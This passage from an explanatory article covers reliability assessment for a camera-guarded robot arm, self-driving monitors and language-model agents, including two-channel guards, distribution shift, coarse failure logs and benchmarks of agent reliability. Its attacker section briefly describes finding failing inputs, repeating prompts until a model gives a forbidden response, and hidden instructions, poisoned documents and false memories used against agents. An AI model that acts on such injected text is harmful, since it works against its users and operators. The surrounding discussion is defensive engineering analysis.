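| Gloved hand, day lighting | 0.15 | 20% | 0.05 | 0.0015 |
| Bare hand, night lighting | 0.10 | 40% | 0.05 | 0.0020 |
| Gloved hand, night lighting | 0.05 | 80% | 0.125 | 0.0050 |

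The pfd is still 0.0092, because the proof does not improve the network. But the proof shows that all the failures lie in the 14.5% of demands outside the region, and the arm can detect such demands as they happen. If it slows down whenever an input lies outside the region, and the lower speed makes nine in ten missed hands harmless, the pfd falls to 0.00092. The arm then works more slowly on those demands, and also whenever an empty workspace produces an image outside the region.

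Scheerer adds that strong properties can replace weak ones, which keeps the number of combinations small. In this example, this replacement works only inside the region. Outside it, the failure probability still ranges from 0.02 to 0.125, so the engineer cannot drop lighting and gloves from the model. Scheerer also warns that computing such regions takes a lot of computation and may not suit systems that have to react quickly, such as cars.

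### A complex channel beside a simple one

The engineer could add a second, much simpler protection alongside the network instead of proving part of the network correct. The arm might have a light curtain, a row of beams that cuts the motor power when a hand interrupts any of them, whatever the network outputs.

Suppose the network misses one hand in 1,000 and the light curtain fails on one demand in 100. If the failures are independent, the combined pfd is 0.00001, but the experiments with redundant programs showed that assuming independence can be badly wrong. In the worst case, the curtain fails on exactly the hands that the network misses, and the pfd remains 0.001.

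In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012), Bev Littlewood and John Rushby avoid this problem with a different kind of number. They ask how likely it is that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that it has some fault that could make it fail on some demand. If the complex channel has a pfd of 0.001 and the simple one is imperfect with probability 0.01, then the probability that both fail on a random demand is at most

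0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

Suppose 100 factories each have a light curtain from an equally careful project, and 99 of the curtains are perfect. In those 99 factories, the arm always stops. In the worst case, the remaining curtain fails whenever the network does, so the pfd in that factory is 0.001. The average pfd over all 100 factories is then 0.00001. The engineer does not know which of the 100 this factory is, so the average is the pfd to use for it.

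The two probabilities can be multiplied because the curtain is either perfect or imperfect before any hand arrives. Its imperfection, unlike its failures, therefore cannot depend on whether the next hand is a difficult one. Multiplying also requires that, given the two probabilities, learning whether the curtain is imperfect would not change the engineer's estimate of how likely the network is to fail on the next demand.

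The two probabilities are also uncertain, and the same mistake may make both wrong. If the specification omits that workers also reach in from above, both channels may fail to cover that case. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a third probability for the chance that a shared misunderstanding undermines both channels. If that chance is 0.0001, the bound rises from 0.00001 to about 0.00011.

A proof is good evidence for a low probability of imperfection. The curtain's software may be a few hundred lines long, with a specification that covers only beams and motor power, and a verifier can check all of it. Records of earlier projects would hardly be enough. Under the formula that Littlewood and Strigini apply to developers, a developer would need to have built 98 guards, all perfect, for the next one to have a 0.99 probability of being perfect. Even with a proof, somebody has to judge how likely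 it is that the specification, the verifier or the wiring is wrong.

### Networks are never possibly perfect

A network cannot replace the light curtain in this argument. Bensalem and colleagues observe that failures of learned components are too easy to find, and they doubt that a perfect, or even possibly perfect, model exists for any real application. Once a tester sees a network miss one hand, that network's probability of imperfection is 1, and the calculation gives 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, the same as for one network. Two networks may still be better than one, but the engineer has to measure how often they fail together.

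Bensalem and colleagues hope that a monitor can make up for this. Their extreme example is a monitor that warns about every input, which makes the network safe but useless. A practical monitor accepts most inputs, and if it learned from examples which ones to accept, it can also be wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, conclude that engineers should trust learned components as little as possible. They recommend surrounding these components with simpler guards, some of them conventional enough to verify, as engineers of critical systems have long done with commercial software whose origins they could not check. They regard proposals for guaranteed safe AI as speculative.

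Bloomfield and Rushby concede that many guards need perception themselves. A light curtain doesn't have to recognise a hand, because anything that breaks the beam triggers it. A guard for a self-driving car has to locate other vehicles, which is difficult without a learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby propose guarding that guard with something simpler or different, and so on until the last layer is conventional. An engineer could therefore use this argument to claim the 0.00001 figure for an arm behind a light curtain, but not for a car whose only guard is another network.

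## Whether a bound still holds when conditions change

The bound of 0.00001 for an arm behind a light curtain applies to the hands, lighting and software that the engineer assessed. The factory may later add a night shift, the supplier may retrain the network, or someone may try to fool the camera. Each change violates a different assumption behind the bound, and some weaken it far more than others.

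### A different mix of demands

A bound from tests on the whole profile can be adjusted for a moderate change in how often different demands occur. If no demand becomes more than r times as likely, the probability of failure on demand can't grow by more than a factor of r. For example, if the share of night work triples and nothing else becomes more common, an upper bound of 0.001 becomes 0.003.

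New kinds of demand weaken the bound more. Suppose 1% of hands are now in a type of glove that never appeared in the tests. The network might miss all of them, so the bound rises from 0.001 to 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01, or about 0.011.

An engineer with separate limits for the four conditions can be more precise. With the original shares, those limits give a pfd of at most 0.0171. If a night shift changes the shares to 40%, 10%, 30% and 20%, the same limits give at most 0.0472, without new tests. A model of the system is therefore best suited to this kind of change, provided its entries are intervals. The factory can keep the shares up to date by counting, without judging the network's answers, but someone has to look for hands that fit none of the four conditions.

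Sometimes the engineer has reason to think the new conditions are easier. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that has completed a winter without failures and now faces summer in the same city. In the example, 14% of winter scenarios are adverse, compared with 9% of summer ones. The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference to count part of the winter record, whereas assessors tend to count all of it or none.

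Their assessor is 90% confident that the vehicle is no worse in summer than in winter and, for each season, 80% confident that it fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The claim being assessed is that it fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. They report a confidence in this claim of 0.844 after 200 summer scenarios without a failure, and 0.899 if the vehicle has also completed 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure. By their figures, the winter record replaces about 120 summer scenarios.

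These confidences are too high for a worst case. The following 100 imaginary vehicles fit all the assessor's beliefs:

| Vehicles | Failure probability in winter | Failure probability in summer | Expected to pass all 1,200 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 62.1 |
| 10 | 0 | just above 0.001 | 8.2 |
| 10 | just above 0.001 | just above 0.001 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 |

Of the 73.3 vehicles that pass, 62.1 satisfy the claim, which gives a confidence of 0.847. The usual formula gives 0.827 without the winter record, so the record adds only 0.02. A longer record can leave the assessor with less confidence than no record at all. With 10,000 clean winter scenarios, the same 100 vehicles give a confidence of 0.755, because those that are perfect in winter and poor in summer are the most likely to pass. Winter driving cannot rule out such vehicles, so the assessor needs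 a separate argument that the vehicle being assessed is not one of them.

### What the failure log leaves out

Even if conditions stay the same, the records may lack details that matter. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. Some logs record that a failure occurred but not which kind, and Salako and Muhammad calculate how much this omission affects the reliability claim.

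The analysis uses conservative Bayesian inference with and without taking the type of failure into account. The assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor errs on at most about one decision in 9 billion. The assessor also believes that neither type of error has a probability below one in 10¹⁵, and wants 95% confidence in the final claim.

The missing detail makes no difference until a failure occurs. Suppose the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. If the log omits types, about 10 billion further correct decisions appear to be enough to restore the lost confidence. If the log includes the type, the monitor needs about 10 trillion, a thousand times as many. The log without types therefore makes the monitor look better than the full evidence justifies.

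The worst case explains why. A monitor that meets the target might make almost all its errors by intervening needlessly, and miss a necessary intervention only once in 10¹⁵ decisions. If the failure in the log was a missed intervention, such a monitor would hardly ever have produced it, so the failure is strong evidence that the monitor does not meet the target. If the assessor sets a minimum only for the total error rate, a monitor that meets the target might be unable to make this type of error at all. Confidence then falls to zero, and no amount of further driving restores it.

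The thousandfold difference comes from an extreme case, in which the system has already made 900 billion correct decisions. After a billion, the study's formulas require about 15 billion more without the type and 18 billion with it. The classical confidence bound is also much less affected in the extreme case, because it depends only on the total number of failures. One failure in 900 billion decisions gives a 95% upper bound of about 5 in a trillion, roughly a twentieth of the error rate in the assessor's claim. The two methods' results mean different things, but an assessor who is asked for 10 trillion more decisions should check whether the prior beliefs are the cause.

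An assessor who has only the coarse log can calculate the confidence for every possible combination of types and report the lowest. Better logging would help more, though it is difficult. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have been needless or may have prevented one. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and Salako and Muhammad do not model mistakes in that reconstruction.

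### Inputs chosen by an attacker

A pfd of one in a million means that failing inputs are rare in normal use. An attacker who knows one of them can present it every time, which raises both that input's probability in the profile and the pfd to 1.

An attacker may not need long to find a rare failure. A program that sends the network 1,000 random images a second, drawn from the operational profile, finds a one-in-a-million failure in about 17 minutes on average. An attacker who has the weights can calculate which pixels to change and may need far fewer attempts. Against a language model, the attacker can repeat a prompt. If the model has a one-in-1,000 chance of giving a forbidden response each time, the attacker has a 63% chance of getting it at least once in 1,000 attempts.

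Formal proof works best against attackers because a verified region contains no failing inputs. But the bound that combines proof and tests, (1 − v) × u, no longer applies, because an attacker can choose inputs outside the region every time, even if the region holds 99% of normal demands.

The engineer can close this gap by making the arm stop whenever an input lies outside the region. An attacker can then use an image outside the region to stop the production line, but not to make the arm hit a hand. This protection still depends on the accuracy of the models in the proof. If the attacker replaces the camera's signal with an old recording of an empty workspace, the network correctly detects no hand in the recording, and the arm could hit a hand that is now in the workspace.

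AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, give attackers more ways to interfere. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists hidden instructions, poisoned documents and false memories that can keep influencing an agent after the original text is gone. It recommends that engineers include expected attacks in the stated operating conditions and test for them. This is sensible, but attackers can still use methods that nobody expected.

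Monitoring can limit how many attempts each user makes and block an input after it has caused a failure, but it cannot detect an attacker who searches for such an input on a private copy of the network and needs to succeed only once.

### After an update

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested. If a hand enters the arm's reach a thousand times a day and the supplier updates the network every month, each version is in use for about 30,000 entries. Even with no failures, the record from one cell would then never support a 95% upper bound below 0.0001 on the probability of failure per entry.

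Regulators often accept a comparison with the old system instead. French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as before, and the US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified procedure for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate how much such a comparison supports. If the old system's pfd is known to be p, and the engineer has confidence c that the new one is no worse, the expected pfd of the new system before any tests is at most

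c × p + (1 − c)

With p = 0.0001 and c = 0.99, this is about 0.0101, a hundred times the old pfd. Almost all of it comes from the remaining 1% of doubt, which allows for a new system that always fails, a possibility that a few tests can rule out.

The old record is not a safe starting point even when the update is certain to be an improvement. Suppose that, of 100 old arms, 90 have a pfd of 0.0001 and 10 have a pfd of 0.01. An update leaves the good arms unchanged and lowers the pfd of the bad ones to 0.001. Before the update, practically no bad arm would pass 1,000 tests. Afterwards, 3.7 of the 10 bad arms would pass on average, along with 81.4 of the good ones, so about one in 23 arms that pass would be bad. Every arm is at least as good as before, but the tests are less likely to reveal the bad ones. Littlewood and colleagues therefore warn that an engineer who uses the old distribution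 as the prior for the new arm will be too optimistic.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* suggests another argument, based on extrapolating the decline in failures over successive versions. Such extrapolation needs careful statistics. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions on which test vehicles in California left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's rate per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month. After allowing for the unusually large variation in the monthly counts, the researchers could no longer distinguish this trend from no change.

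Proofs are easier to carry over. If the update changes only the network, the proofs about the braking software and the light curtain still hold. The engineer has to run the verifier again on the new network, but doesn't have to wait for new demands. The factory can also replay recordings of hands through the new network, as long as the supplier did not use them to train or select it. Replay works less well for a vehicle, because different steering would have led to different images.

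Monitoring can rebuild the rest of the evidence in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this approach for aircraft. Test flights may provide enough confidence for a small fleet's first six months, though not for the aircraft type's whole lifetime. If those months pass without a failure, they support confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet. The supplier of the arm could likewise update ten cells before the other 990. This works only if someone notices the failures, and the light curtain can help by recording each time a hand breaks a beam when the network gave no warning.

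### Language models and agents

A general-purpose language model can face all these changes at once. Its users ask different questions, some users attack it, and its supplier may replace it at short notice. With agents, evaluators must also decide what counts as a failure. For example, an agent might book the right flight after reading another customer's file.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve measures of reliability in four groups. They tested 15 models five times on each of 165 general office and research tasks and 26 requests to a simulated airline help desk.

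| Group | What it measures | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, steps and cost | Outcomes often vary, even for the newest models |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives tool faults, new data formats and rephrased requests | Tool faults do little harm, but rephrasing still matters for many models |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | Confidence has become more accurate, but often fails to separate successes from failures |
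| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the consequences are | Violations have become rarer, and wrong charges or refunds are the most common |

Models released over the 24 months to mid-2026 became much more accurate, but their overall reliability scores improved only slightly. An agent can fail every run of a task and still get a perfect 1 for outcome consistency, because the measure is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. The measure for rephrased requests compares average accuracy before and after rephrasing, so it would miss a model that loses some right answers and gains as many others. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that answers can change between right and wrong in this way while accuracy stays stable.

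Rabanser and colleagues do not offer a failure probability. They explain that the classical definition of reliability requires a clear notion of failure, a known distribution of demands and fixed operating conditions, and that agents currently have none of these. Their tests exclude deliberate attacks. If an agent solved all 26 airline tasks, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability would still be 11%, assuming the tasks are random draws from the airline's real requests. Running each task five times does not produce 130 independent tests.

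A similar problem occurs with simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts are grouped into families of four closely related questions. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Each of the five got at least one answer right in every family, so they were generally able to do the tasks. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models.

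Much of the drop to 86% follows from the ordinary error rate. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The error rate on single tries is also not a pfd for any particular user. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts, so the benchmark has a higher share of difficult cases than a random sample of easy questions would.

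A confidence bound for one narrow use works best for such models. An airline could draw 2,995 real refund requests at random and have its staff check how the agent handled each. If they found no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.001 for that airline, its current customers and that version of the agent. Pan and colleagues stress that such evidence no longer applies when the model, its documents or its tools change.

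Formal proof can still protect the airline from some of the agent's mistakes. A conventional program outside the agent's control can check every refund before the airline pays it, and engineers can prove that the program blocks any refund above $500 without a supervisor's approval. That proof holds whatever the customer writes and whichever model the airline installs next, but the program could still allow a wrong refund of $400. The program can also record every refund the agent attempts, so the airline would know the total, and staff could check a random sample to estimate how often the agent gets refunds wrong. Failure rates usually can't be calculated from public reports of AI incidents, because those reports rarely state how many tasks the systems performed.
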